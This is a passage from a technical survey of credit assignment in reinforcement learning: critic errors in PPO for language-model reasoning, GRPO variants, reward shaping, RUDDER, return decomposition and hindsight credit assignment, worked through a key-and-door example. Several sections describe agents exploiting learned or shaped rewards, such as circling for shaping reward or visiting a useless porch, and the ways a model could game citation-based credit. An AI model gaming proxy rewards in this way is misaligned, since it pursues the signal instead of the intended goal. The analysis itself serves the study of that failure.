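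Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition problems. The critic's estimates came within 0.05 of the true value in at most 65% of cases, and less often early in training. The researchers also compared five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic identified the best step about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Its errors grew as solutions got longer. The researchers suggest that the critic relied on memorisation for the early steps, which resemble its training data, and could not generalise to the more varied later ones.

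This critic scored well on the standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. But a critic can easily reach such a score without any information about individual steps. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that only distinguished between these two groups would explain 81% of the variance while giving every step of a solution the same value. It would make a good baseline, but bootstrapping from it would provide no information about which step to take.

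VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh samples. At each reasoning step, the model writes nine continuations from the current text, and their average reward estimates the state's value. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it. These estimates are noisy but correct on average, even with a single continuation, so using them doesn't change the training objective. They came within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. In many of those cases the outcome must have been nearly certain already, since nine continuations can average 4/9 or 5/9 but nothing within 0.05 of one half.

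Because VinePPO kept PPO's other settings, the comparison isolates the effect of the value estimates. Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one third for the smaller. VinePPO needs to be able to restart from any intermediate state, so it has the same limits as the replays described earlier.

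### A critic that taught a model to be brief

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a critic's errors trained the policy toward an unintended objective. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). An automatic checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of length. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

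Yuan and colleagues trace this to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the less complete it is. As a critic, it therefore predicts rising values along the response even when the reasoning makes no progress, so every token gets a positive TD error. If the prediction rises by $c$ per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, GAE gives an early token a credit of about $20c$ and a token ten places from the end about $8c$, leaving aside the final reward. Their plots of the advantages show a stronger positive bias for earlier tokens, which they blame for the shorter answers.

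The bias favoured tokens far from the reward. A critic's errors can shift credit towards tokens near the reward or far from it, depending on the kind of error.

Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. It first trains the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's own targets, so that the final reward reaches every token at full strength, while the policy keeps a smaller $\lambda$. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, the models solved the following shares of AIME problems in a single attempt:

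| Method | Policy's $\lambda$ | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no critic | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

The version in the last row uses the critic only as a baseline. Its updates are unbiased, but it did much worse than the versions with some bootstrapping. This supports the view that, with limited training, a decent critic's bias can do less harm than the noise it removes. With responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

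Yuan and colleagues also argue that using an arbitrary value function in GAE adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation does not support this for $\lambda$ below 1. It removes the prediction for the current state, as the baseline proof allows, but the predictions for later states remain in the estimated returns. The critic that doesn't distinguish the key from the coin is a counterexample, since at $\lambda = 0.95$ it reverses the sign of the expected update.

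### VAPO and the length of the response

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended this work, again with a 32-billion-parameter model. They point out that at $\lambda = 0.95$ a reward 100 tokens away keeps only 0.6% of its weight, so predictions dominate the credit in longer responses. Their remedy makes $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

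This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Removing the rule lowered the average score on the 2024 AIME problems from 60 to 45.

However, the rule carries almost none of the final reward back to the start of the response. The first token receives it with a weight of $\lambda^l$, which is about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, at any length. Only tokens in the last twentieth of the response receive more than 37% of the reward. For earlier tokens, the rule averages the critic's predictions over a longer stretch, so a single bad prediction does less damage. The rule still depends on a good critic, as the other tests show. The score was 11 without the critic's preliminary training and 33 without separate values of $\lambda$ for critic and policy.

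Yue and colleagues present VAPO as evidence that methods with critics can beat methods without them, because DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, scored 50. VAPO's lead is partly due to other changes. It also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without that it scored 54. The remaining four points are about one problem, since the two 2024 exams have 30 problems in total.

### Group averages in place of a critic

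GRPO has no critic, so it avoids a critic's errors. Its baseline is the group's average reward, which estimates the value of the starting state only. That average includes the response's own reward, so the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged doesn't strictly apply, but with eight independent responses this only shrinks the expected update to seven eighths of its size.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect. The standard deviation is about 0.5 on a problem that the model solves half the time, and about 0.1 on one that it solves 1% of the time. With large groups, the division therefore multiplies the harder problem's weight relative to the other by five. This changes how the learner trades one problem off against another, though not which answers to a problem are better.

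*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how GiGPO adds a comparison between steps to GRPO's uniform credit. GiGPO finds steps in different episodes where the agent had the same observation, such as the same web page, and compares the discounted returns that followed. A step gets extra credit if its return was above the average for that observation.

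Grouping steps by matching observations can hide the same information that the critic lacked in the key example. The porch looks the same whichever item the agent holds, so the porch group mixes returns of 5 and 0, and whatever the agent did there gets credit or blame for the key. But the learner uses the observed returns, with the group average only as a baseline, so these errors average out. The exception is when the agent sees the same observation twice in an episode. The later return then depends on the earlier action and also enters that action's baseline, which violates an assumption of the proof.

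The 2026 paper proposes a successor, GACA, which changes the mix of episode-level and step-level credit from one decision to the next. It relies more on step-level credit where the model's response was improbable by the model's own estimate, on the theory that such decisions are more likely to matter. The paper reports these success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop:

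| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, earlier published result | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO, earlier published result | 86.7% | 67.4% |
| GiGPO, updated software | 93.3% | 73.2% (up to 30 steps instead of 15) |
| GACA | 96.9% | 81.0% (up to 15 steps) |

As with the action-dependent baselines, implementation can affect scores more than the method does. GiGPO's ALFWorld score differs by 6.6 points between two published set-ups, which is more than GACA's lead over the higher score. In GACA's software, a version with only episode-level credit, much like GRPO, scored 85.9%, 13 points above the published GRPO result.

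The comparisons within GACA's own software are more informative. Step-level credit alone scored 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two scored 93.1%. Shuffling GACA's weights among the steps of each episode lowered its score from 96.9% to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get the finer credit. Each setting was trained only once, and the error margins cover only repeated evaluation of the trained model.

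Another successor, *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), has the model identify the important steps itself. An agent that searches for documents periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that supplied critical evidence. In successful episodes, the cited turns get extra credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult search questions, the method beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test has 83 questions, so the leads amount to about seven and five questions.

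Unlike a baseline, this extra credit can change what the policy learns. Suppose a search has no effect on success, the agent succeeds half the time, and the model always cites the search. If the search's credit is +1.5 after a success and −1 after a failure, the average is +0.25, so the useless search becomes more common. Yin and colleagues warn that a model could also cite every turn. As a safeguard, they look for similar turns in other attempts at the same question and withdraw the extra credit if a failed attempt also cited a similar turn. This would remove the bias in the example whenever the procedure finds a match. Searches that retrieve largely the same documents count as similar, but a useless search with no match in the other attempts would keep its extra credit.

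## Return decomposition: moving a late reward to earlier steps

Return decomposition moves the reward to earlier steps, whereas baselines and critics leave it where the environment put it. The method takes a finished episode, estimates how much each step contributed to the return, and assigns that amount to the step as its reward, so the agent is rewarded for the key at the step where it picks it up. These new rewards are a surrogate signal, and an agent may find a way to collect them without earning the return they are meant to divide up. This risk depends largely on whether the new rewards in an episode always add up to its actual return.

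### Extra rewards that cancel

Researchers first met this problem in reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards by hand to guide an agent through a long task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

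In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

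The solution is to take back on the return journey whatever the agent received on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adding this reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along Klassen's row, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives $-4$. The total reward for the round trip is $-2$, the same as before the designer added anything.

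Over an episode of $N$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential after the end of the episode to zero, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot change because it does not control the starting state. Shaping changes every action-value from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ to $Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, because the added rewards from any state $s$ onward sum to $-\Phi(s)$. This shift is the same for all actions in the state, so it leaves every advantage unchanged.

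Setting the final potential to zero is easy to forget. If an episode stops at a time limit and the agent keeps the potential of its last state, it has an incentive to end in a high-potential state, even if that state doesn't lead to reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment. According to the online chapter *Reward Shaping*, this converse relies on an assumption about state transitions that later researchers weakened. Others extended the original theorem to potentials that change over time, as they do when a program learns them during training.

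In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial action-values come from the potential. The potential is therefore like a first guess. A bad guess slows learning but doesn't change the agent's goal.

In the key example without discounting, a designer could set the potential to 5 while the agent holds the key and to 0 otherwise. The agent would then get 5 on taking the key and $5 - 5 = 0$ at the door, which would remove the delay. But the designer would have to know in advance that the key is worth 5. Otherwise, the learner has to estimate its value from data.

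### How RUDDER divides up the return

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed RUDDER to do this with finished episodes. They treat all the rewards in an episode as if they arrived together at the end. They then train an LSTM, a neural network with an internal memory that it updates at every step, to predict the return of the whole episode from the steps so far. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the payments are

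$$\hat r_0 = g_0, \qquad \hat r_t = g_t - g_{t-1} \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T$$

After the last step, the method adds a final correction of $G_0 - g_T$, the actual return minus the last prediction. The predictions cancel in the sum, so the redistributed rewards add up to $G_0$ however bad the predictions are.

With perfect predictions in the key example, the first redistributed reward is 5 for the key and 1 for the coin. Each apple gives a reward equal to its own value, and the porch and the door give none. A learner that compares the first redistributed rewards can then rank the items after trying each one once, whereas a Monte Carlo learner needs about 100 episodes with each.

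The network learns its predictions from the same noisy returns, but it can reduce the noise because the apples are visible. Once it has learned that each apple adds its own value to the return, it can account for all 200 of them, and what remains is exactly 5 or 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of someone who repairs and sells watches and wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. Delivery costs vary a lot, but if the person learns from past records that bad weather explains much of the variation, the effect of the brand is easier to see. If the agent's observations contained no information about the apples' values, a predictor couldn't account for them in this way.

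"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" reports a first attempt to use the LSTM as a critic, which failed. Returns vary so much at the start of an episode that early predictions are hard to learn. Less is left to chance near the end, so prediction errors there are more informative, and they train the network to remember earlier events that would have improved the prediction. Once the network stores such an event, its predictions change from the moment the event occurs, and that change becomes the reward assigned to the event. In one task, RUDDER found the solution while the LSTM's errors were still too large for it to work as a critic.

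### What the theorems guarantee

Two reward schemes are return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected return under both. They are *strictly* return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for each individual episode. RUDDER's redistributed rewards meet the stricter condition as long as they include the final correction. Redistribution therefore leaves the best policies unchanged, which is the paper's first theorem.

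The second theorem describes a redistribution that removes the delay altogether. Call a redistribution *optimal* if, after any state and action, the later payments add up to zero on average. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this is the case exactly when the expected payment is the difference between consecutive action-values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t \mid \text{steps } t-1 \text{ and } t\,\big] = q_t - q_{t-1}$$

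Here $q_t$ is the action-value of the state and action at step $t$ when the whole return arrives at the end, so it includes the reward for apples the agent has already picked. One direction of the proof is short. The redistributed rewards after step $t$ add up to the final action-value minus $q_t$. Since $q_t$ is already the expected value of the final action-value, the expected difference is zero.

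By the third theorem, the average payment for an action under an optimal redistribution is then its action-value minus a term that depends only on the state:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t \mid s_t, a_t\big] = q_t - \psi^\pi(s_t)$$

The last term works like a baseline. The learner can therefore rank actions by their immediate payments and ignore everything that comes later.

For a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the optimal reward to assign to a step is the change in the probability of success. VinePPO estimates this change.

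The theorems have very different requirements. The first holds for any predictions, so it can't be used to check whether the reward goes to the right steps. The third requires the redistribution to be optimal. A redistribution that is optimal for one policy may not be optimal for the next, so the network has to keep learning as the policy changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also point out the difficulty of proving that training converges to the best policy, even though the best policy stays the same.

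### When later states hide the cause

A good predictor can still assign the reward to the wrong step. In the key-and-door example, the state at the door shows whether the agent holds the key. A network that uses only the latest state can therefore predict the door's reward perfectly without having responded to the key at step 0. All the reward then goes to the last step, so the redistribution does not help the agent. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem, because the later state explains the reward so well that the earlier action gets no credit.

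To fix this, they give the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the states themselves, and they use a key and a door to explain why this helps. If part of the state is 1 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise, it changes only when the agent picks up the key. At every later step the difference is zero, so the network can predict the reward only if it stores the change when it happens.

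The argument assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so that none contains information about an earlier one. Many environments break this assumption. If an agent walks faster with a key, every later difference shows that it has the key, and the network can again predict the reward without storing the original choice. In the Atari experiments, the network received the complete current frame along with the difference between two frames, so its input still contained some of the information the method was supposed to hide.

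### Paying for the porch

The near predictor from the key example shows what the final correction does. This time the agent can turn back before the porch, which ends the episode without a reward from the door. The network trains on 90 recorded episodes. The agent reached the porch in 50 of them, 45 times with the key, and turned back in the other 40. Only the door's reward is redistributed. The coin still gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the apples' rewards average out.

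If the network's input omits the key, its best prediction before the porch is the overall average, $45 \times 5 / 90 = 2.5$. On the porch the best prediction is $45 \times 5 / 50 = 4.5$. Both numbers are correct averages for the recorded episodes. They lead to these payments:

| Episode | First payment | Porch | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the door with the key | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
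| Reaches the door without the key | 2.5 | 2 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Turns back | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

The porch receives 2 although it contributes nothing to the reward. The totals are still right, so a learner that uses complete episodes correctly values the key at 5 and the coin at 1.

If the designers leave out the correction, the agent gets 4.5 for going to the door with the key. If it goes with the coin instead, it gets the same 4.5 plus 1 for the coin, or 5.5 in total. The best policy under this reward is to take the coin and visit the porch. Switching from the key to the coin raises the learned reward by 1 and lowers the true return by 4, so the learned reward is a hackable proxy in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

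A learner that reads action-values from immediate payments alone still chooses wrongly when the correction is kept. The first payment is 2.5 for the key and $2.5 + 1 = 3.5$ for the coin, so the learner takes the coin. It also credits the step onto the porch with 2, even when it has no key, because it ignores the correction of −4.5 that comes later. Ranking actions by immediate payments requires an optimal redistribution, and this one isn't optimal, since the expected later payment on the porch is 0.5 with the key and −4.5 without it.

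In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread the correction evenly over the whole episode. The totals are still right, but a correction of −4.5 spread over about 200 steps is only about −0.02 per step, so the porch would still appear to be worth almost 2.

They also describe a way to repair an imperfect redistribution. A second model learns to predict the later redistributed rewards, and the learner moves these to earlier steps as well. If the agent always goes on to the porch, the rewards after the first choice add up to 2.5 with the key and −2.5 without it. Moving these sums to the first choice raises its redistributed reward to 5 for the key and lowers it to 0 for the coin, plus the coin's own reward of 1. The porch's reward falls to zero, and the redistribution is then optimal.

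But the second model's input must include the key. Otherwise its best prediction on the porch is the average correction in the recorded episodes, $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 4.5 = 0$, which corrects nothing. Because that average is zero, designers who checked only the average would miss the problem at first. Once the agent started visiting the porch with the coin, the average would fall towards −4.5, so it is worth monitoring throughout training.

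Discounting creates a further difficulty. The first theorem is about undiscounted returns, and all the experiments with RUDDER use $\gamma = 1$. Suppose the agent passes a picture of a key at step 10, which wrongly raises the prediction by 2, and the correction subtracts the 2 at the door about 190 steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the correction is discounted to about 15% of its size as seen from step 10, so looking at the picture is still worth about 1.7 to the agent. Potential-based shaping avoids this by including $\gamma$ in its formula. An agent that holds a potential of 2 loses 0.02 at each step it keeps it, so the discounted shaping rewards cancel.

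Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that "reward redistribution may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals". They argue that a feedforward network would be more prone to this than an LSTM, because it has no memory and must predict the return from scratch at every step. Each fluctuation in its predictions then becomes part of the redistributed reward. An LSTM changes its prediction mainly when it stores something new, and the errors in successive predictions tend to be similar, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. This helps against random fluctuations but not in the porch example, where the prediction rises because of a real pattern in the data.

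### Three tasks made to be difficult

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks, each designed to expose a weakness in an older method. They measured how many episodes a learner needed to reach 90% of the best expected return and ran 100 trials for each setting.

In the first task, an agent moves on a 31 by 31 grid that contains a bomb. If it visits the bomb, it has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. The immediate rewards favor running away, because each step towards the bomb gives a negative reward and each step away gives a positive one. RUDDER was faster than Monte Carlo learning, Monte Carlo tree search (which simulates possible futures) and a bootstrapping learner at every delay tested, with p-values below $10^{-12}$.

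In the second task, the agent chooses one of two branches of a tree and then moves at random. Every state it visits adds a fixed amount to a reward that arrives at the end. The task is like the watch problem, but with a lot of noise in the reward that the network can predict from its inputs. RUDDER again learned faster than the alternatives, with p-values below $10^{-8}$.

In the third task, described earlier, the correct first two moves bring an immediate penalty of 50 and a reward of 150 at the end. The methods compared with RUDDER included three forms of reward shaping. They learned more slowly than RUDDER even with potentials built from its own reward redistribution ($p < 10^{-17}$). Shaping adds rewards but leaves the original ones in place, so the learner still has to deal with the delayed reward and the distracting penalty. The comparison omits Monte Carlo learning, which does well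 on this task.

The results are good evidence that RUDDER handles the problems it was designed for. Its speed-ups over several methods also appear to grow exponentially with the delay, though this is a pattern in measured learning times over a limited range of delays. The researchers measured learning time in episodes, which leaves out the computation needed to train the LSTM. They mention this extra computation as a reason RUDDER may not be worthwhile when rewards come promptly.

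### The Atari results

In the larger test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari video games, training on 200 million frames of each game with three random seeds. They had tuned the settings shared by both methods for PPO alone, so those settings don't favour RUDDER.

RUDDER had the higher average score over the course of training in 32 games, and the higher score at the end in 29. A fair coin would come up heads at least 29 times in 52 tosses about a quarter of the time, so the second count on its own is weak evidence. The median change in the final score was a gain of about 8%. The results for individual games are more interesting:

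| Game | PPO, final score | PPO with RUDDER, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |

The researchers identified the first four as games in which a high score depends on learning from delayed rewards. RUDDER did much better in all of them, and the redistributed rewards mostly make sense. In Bowling, points come only at the end of a turn, and RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Seaquest, it rewarded the agent's submarine for surfacing to refill its oxygen. In Venture, it rewarded the agent for entering a room with treasure and then for approaching the treasure. An agent can't gain reward overall by going in and out of such a room if the prediction falls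 again when it leaves, for the same reason that a potential stops the bicycle from circling.

The researchers mostly blamed the LSTM for RUDDER's poor results. They attributed them to explaining away in Double Dunk, overfitting to the first levels in Qbert, and spurious redistributed rewards in Hero. Of these experiments, Hero is the closest to the porch example. The spurious rewards might have attracted the agent to useless events or only made its updates noisier, and the score alone doesn't show which. Replaying the trained agent and comparing its total redistributed reward, without the correction, to its actual score would distinguish the two.

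Skiing, another game with a long delay before the reward, showed no change. In games like this, it may matter that the researchers saved time by training the LSTM on pieces of 512 steps instead of complete games. The network treats the start of each piece as the start of an episode, and PPO's critic estimates the rewards that come after the piece ends, so a reward more than 512 steps away can reach an earlier action only through the critic. This brings back the errors of bootstrapping. It also makes the exact equality between redistributed rewards and returns, which protects the agent from the porch, depend on the critic.

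### Decomposition without a final correction

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, describe several later methods. Most of them learn a reward for each state and action and give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the outcome reward. The most direct version minimises the squared difference between the episode's reward $R$ and the sum of the learned step rewards $\hat r$:

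$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The learned rewards add up to the true return only as closely as the model fits it, and nothing corrects the remaining error. Even a perfect fit doesn't determine which steps get the reward. In the key example, a model could fit the recorded episodes perfectly by assigning the reward of 5 to picking up the key, to opening the door, or in equal shares of 0.025 to the 200 steps on which the agent carries the key.

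Only the first puts the whole reward on the action that earned it. The second leaves the delay unchanged. The third helps because the agent starts to receive reward soon after taking the key, but it also lets the agent gain reward by delaying. If the agent can take 400 steps before going to the door, it collects 10 for carrying the key, even though the door still gives only 5.

A simpler method divides the return equally among all the steps, much as Minsky considered doing. The redistributed rewards in each episode add up to the original return, and there is no learned model for the agent to exploit. In the key example, the average reward at step 0 is the true value of the key or the coin divided by the number of steps, so the two are ranked correctly. But the noise shrinks by the same factor, so the learner needs as many episodes as with Monte Carlo credit.

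Randomised decomposition lies between these two. It fits the predicted rewards of a random selection of steps to the return of the whole episode, which takes less computation than adding up every step. If the partial sum is scaled up to the full length, the expected error equals the ordinary squared error plus the variance caused by the selection. Suppose the method selects 20 of 200 steps and multiplies their sum by 10. If a single step has the whole reward of 5, the result is 50 in a tenth of the selections and 0 in the rest, a variance of 225. If all the steps share the reward equally, the variance is zero. The method therefore favours spreading a reward across steps, even when one action produced all of it.

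Lin and colleagues propose a method called Diaster, which learns rewards for stretches of an episode. They cut an episode in two at a random point and train a recurrent network so that the rewards of the two parts add up to the total:

$$\hat R(\text{first part}) + \hat R(\text{second part}) \approx R$$

The reward assigned to a step is how much $\hat R$ grows when that step is added to the steps before it. A second network learns the average assigned reward for each state-action pair, and the agent trains on these averages. This resembles RUDDER, but the agent never receives a correction for the particular episode.

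They prove that the average total of the payments under the current policy equals that policy's average return, to the extent that the networks fit, and they call the learned reward return-equivalent in expectation. This is weaker than return equivalence as defined above, which must hold for every policy with the same reward function. For example, on the 90 recorded episodes, the network can learn payments of 4.5 for every episode that reaches the door and 0 for every one that turns back if its input leaves out the key. The average is $50 \times 4.5 / 90 = 2.5$, which matches the true average. But an agent that always takes the coin and visits the porch collects payments totalling 5.5, while its true return is 1.

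Diaster keeps training its networks on new episodes, so the reward it assigns to the porch would fall as evidence accumulated. How much the agent exploits the error before then depends on how quickly the networks adapt to changes in the policy.

| Method | What each step receives | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | The original reward plus a change in potential | Every episode's return, apart from a term set by the starting state |
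| RUDDER | The change in the predicted return, with a correction at the end | Every episode's return |
| Equal shares | The return divided by the number of steps | Every episode's return |
| Least-squares and randomised decomposition | A learned reward | Returns, as far as the model fits |
| Diaster | The average change in a learned reward for the episode so far | The current policy's average return, as far as the networks fit |

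Lin and colleagues report that Diaster learned faster and performed better than earlier decomposition methods on simulated robots and mazes. They created the delay by hiding the reward at each step and giving the agent the total at the end of the episode. They also assume that an episode's reward is a sum of hidden step rewards.

Recovering hidden rewards is a common test of decomposition, but a weak test of long-term credit assignment. A robot's hidden reward for moving forward comes almost immediately after the movement, so a method that recovers the hidden rewards has removed the delay. In the key example, the hidden reward is the 5 at the door, and recovering it perfectly would still leave the agent with a 200-step delay, so success on the robot tasks doesn't show that a method would find the key.

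### Sending value back through memory

Temporal Value Transport relies on an agent with a memory of its past observations. Lin and colleagues explain that it uses the recall of specific memories to credit past actions. If the agent recalls taking the key when it reaches the door, the method can send some of the value expected at the door directly back to the step where it took the key. The 200 steps in between don't weaken this signal, whereas they would weaken an eligibility trace.

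The value sent back is an extra reward, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call fictitious. They object that the method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose that the door in the key example gives a reward of only 0.8, so the coin, with a reward of 1, is the better choice. If the method sends the full 0.8 back to the key and the agent still receives 0.8 at the door, the key appears to be worth 1.6, and the agent learns to take it. Subtracting from the later step whatever the method adds to the earlier one would prevent this.

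Such a link may not identify a cause. The agent has an incentive to recall whatever helps it predict the reward, and many memories may do this equally well. A glimpse of the key in its hand at step 50 predicts the door's reward as reliably as the memory of picking it up. If the method sends value back to the glimpse, looking at the key becomes rewarding in itself, and an agent that can choose where to look may spend its time looking at the key.

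The same applies to the links that RUDDER's network learns. Both methods learn associations between earlier events and later rewards. In the key example, the association at step 0 is also the causal effect. To test whether the glimpse at step 50 has a causal effect, one would have to restore the episode at that step, make the agent look away in half of the repetitions, and check whether the door still opens. The door would open every time the agent had the key, whether or not it looked away.

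## Hindsight credit assignment: asking which actions made the outcome likelier

Unlike return decomposition, which moves a late reward to earlier steps, hindsight credit assignment leaves each reward where it is. It works backwards from the outcome to estimate how likely each earlier action was. If an agent takes a key half the time and can open a door only with that key, then seeing the door open raises the probability that the agent took the key from one half to one. The size of that rise measures how much taking the key contributed.

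*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method to address four weaknesses of the usual estimates. Full returns are noisy, and bootstrapping fails when the critic cannot distinguish between states. Eligibility traces treat recent actions as the relevant ones. An episode normally provides evidence only about the actions the agent took in it.

### From Bayes' rule to an advantage

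Suppose the agent starts in state $s$ and reaches state $y$ after $k$ steps. The hindsight distribution $h_k(a\mid s,y)$ is the probability that its first action was $a$, given that it later reached $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$h_k(a\mid s,y) = \frac{P(s_k=y\mid s,a)\;\pi(a\mid s)}{P(s_k=y\mid s)}$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the hindsight ratio:

$$\frac{h_k(a\mid s,y)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(s_k=y\mid s,a)}{P(s_k=y\mid s)}$$

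The right-hand side is the chance of reaching $y$ after action $a$, divided by the chance under the policy as a whole. A ratio of 2 means the action doubles the chance, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference.

The action-value adds up the rewards of later states, each weighted by the chance of reaching that state after $a$. Multiplying by the ratio converts the chances under the ordinary policy into exactly these chances, so the learner can use episodes that began with any action. Subtracting the state's value gives the advantage, here without discounting:

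$$A^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\Big(\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1\Big)\,r_k\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward of the action and $r^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average immediate reward in that state.

In the key example, the average immediate reward at the first step is 0.5. The agent opens the door in half of its episodes. An opened door implies the key, so $h(\text{key}) = 1$ and the ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$. The coin's ratio is 0. The apples average out to zero, which leaves

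$$A(\text{key}) = (0 - 0.5) + 0.5\times(2-1)\times5 = 2$$
$$A(\text{coin}) = (1 - 0.5) + 0.5\times(0-1)\times5 = -2$$

These are the true advantages, and the calculation does not use the 200-step delay. If the agent takes the key 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.11 and the key's advantage falls to 0.4, which is also correct.

Suppose the agent knocks half the time when it stands on the porch, and knocking has no effect. Among the episodes in which it stood there with the key and the door opened, it also knocked in half. The ratio is therefore 1, so the bracket is zero and knocking gets no credit for the door's reward.

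### What a wrong ratio does

The learner trains a classifier to predict the hindsight distribution. The classifier takes an earlier state and a later one as input, and the label is the action the agent took in the earlier state. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect this to be easier than modelling the whole environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states.

The model's output is a surrogate signal, but it only multiplies rewards the agent has actually received, so the agent can't get hindsight credit for producing something that merely looks like success. In the earlier camera example, a tilted coin earned a predicted reward of 5 on the porch. With hindsight weights on the door's actual reward, the tilted coin earns nothing there, because the reward being weighted is zero.

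The model can still credit real rewards to the wrong actions. Let $h$ now be its probability for the key after the door has opened, with $1-h$ for the coin. The key's estimated lead over the coin is $10h - 6$. This is correctly 4 when $h = 1$, but negative when $h$ is below 0.6. An untrained model that returns the policy's own probabilities has $h = 0.5$. All its ratios are 1, so only immediate rewards affect the credits. The key gets −0.5 and the coin +0.5, the same as for a learner that ignores the door.

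Immediate rewards count in full from the start, while distant rewards count only as far as the model has linked them to the action, so the method favors immediate rewards until the model has learned some of these links. In the key-and-door task, the link is easy to learn because every opened door is a clear example of it, but the agent must still take the key often enough to produce such examples.

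### Conditioning on the return

Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version that looks back from the return of the whole episode. If $h_z(a\mid s,z)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ given a return of $z$, then

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h_z(a\mid s,G)}\Big)G \;\Big|\; s,a\Big]$$

A single number is easier to handle than a state, and this version needs no critic. But the formula holds only if every return that is possible from the state could have followed action $a$. The key example without apples breaks this condition. A return of 5 always means the key and a return of 1 always means the coin, so if the agent takes the key with probability $p$, the formula gives

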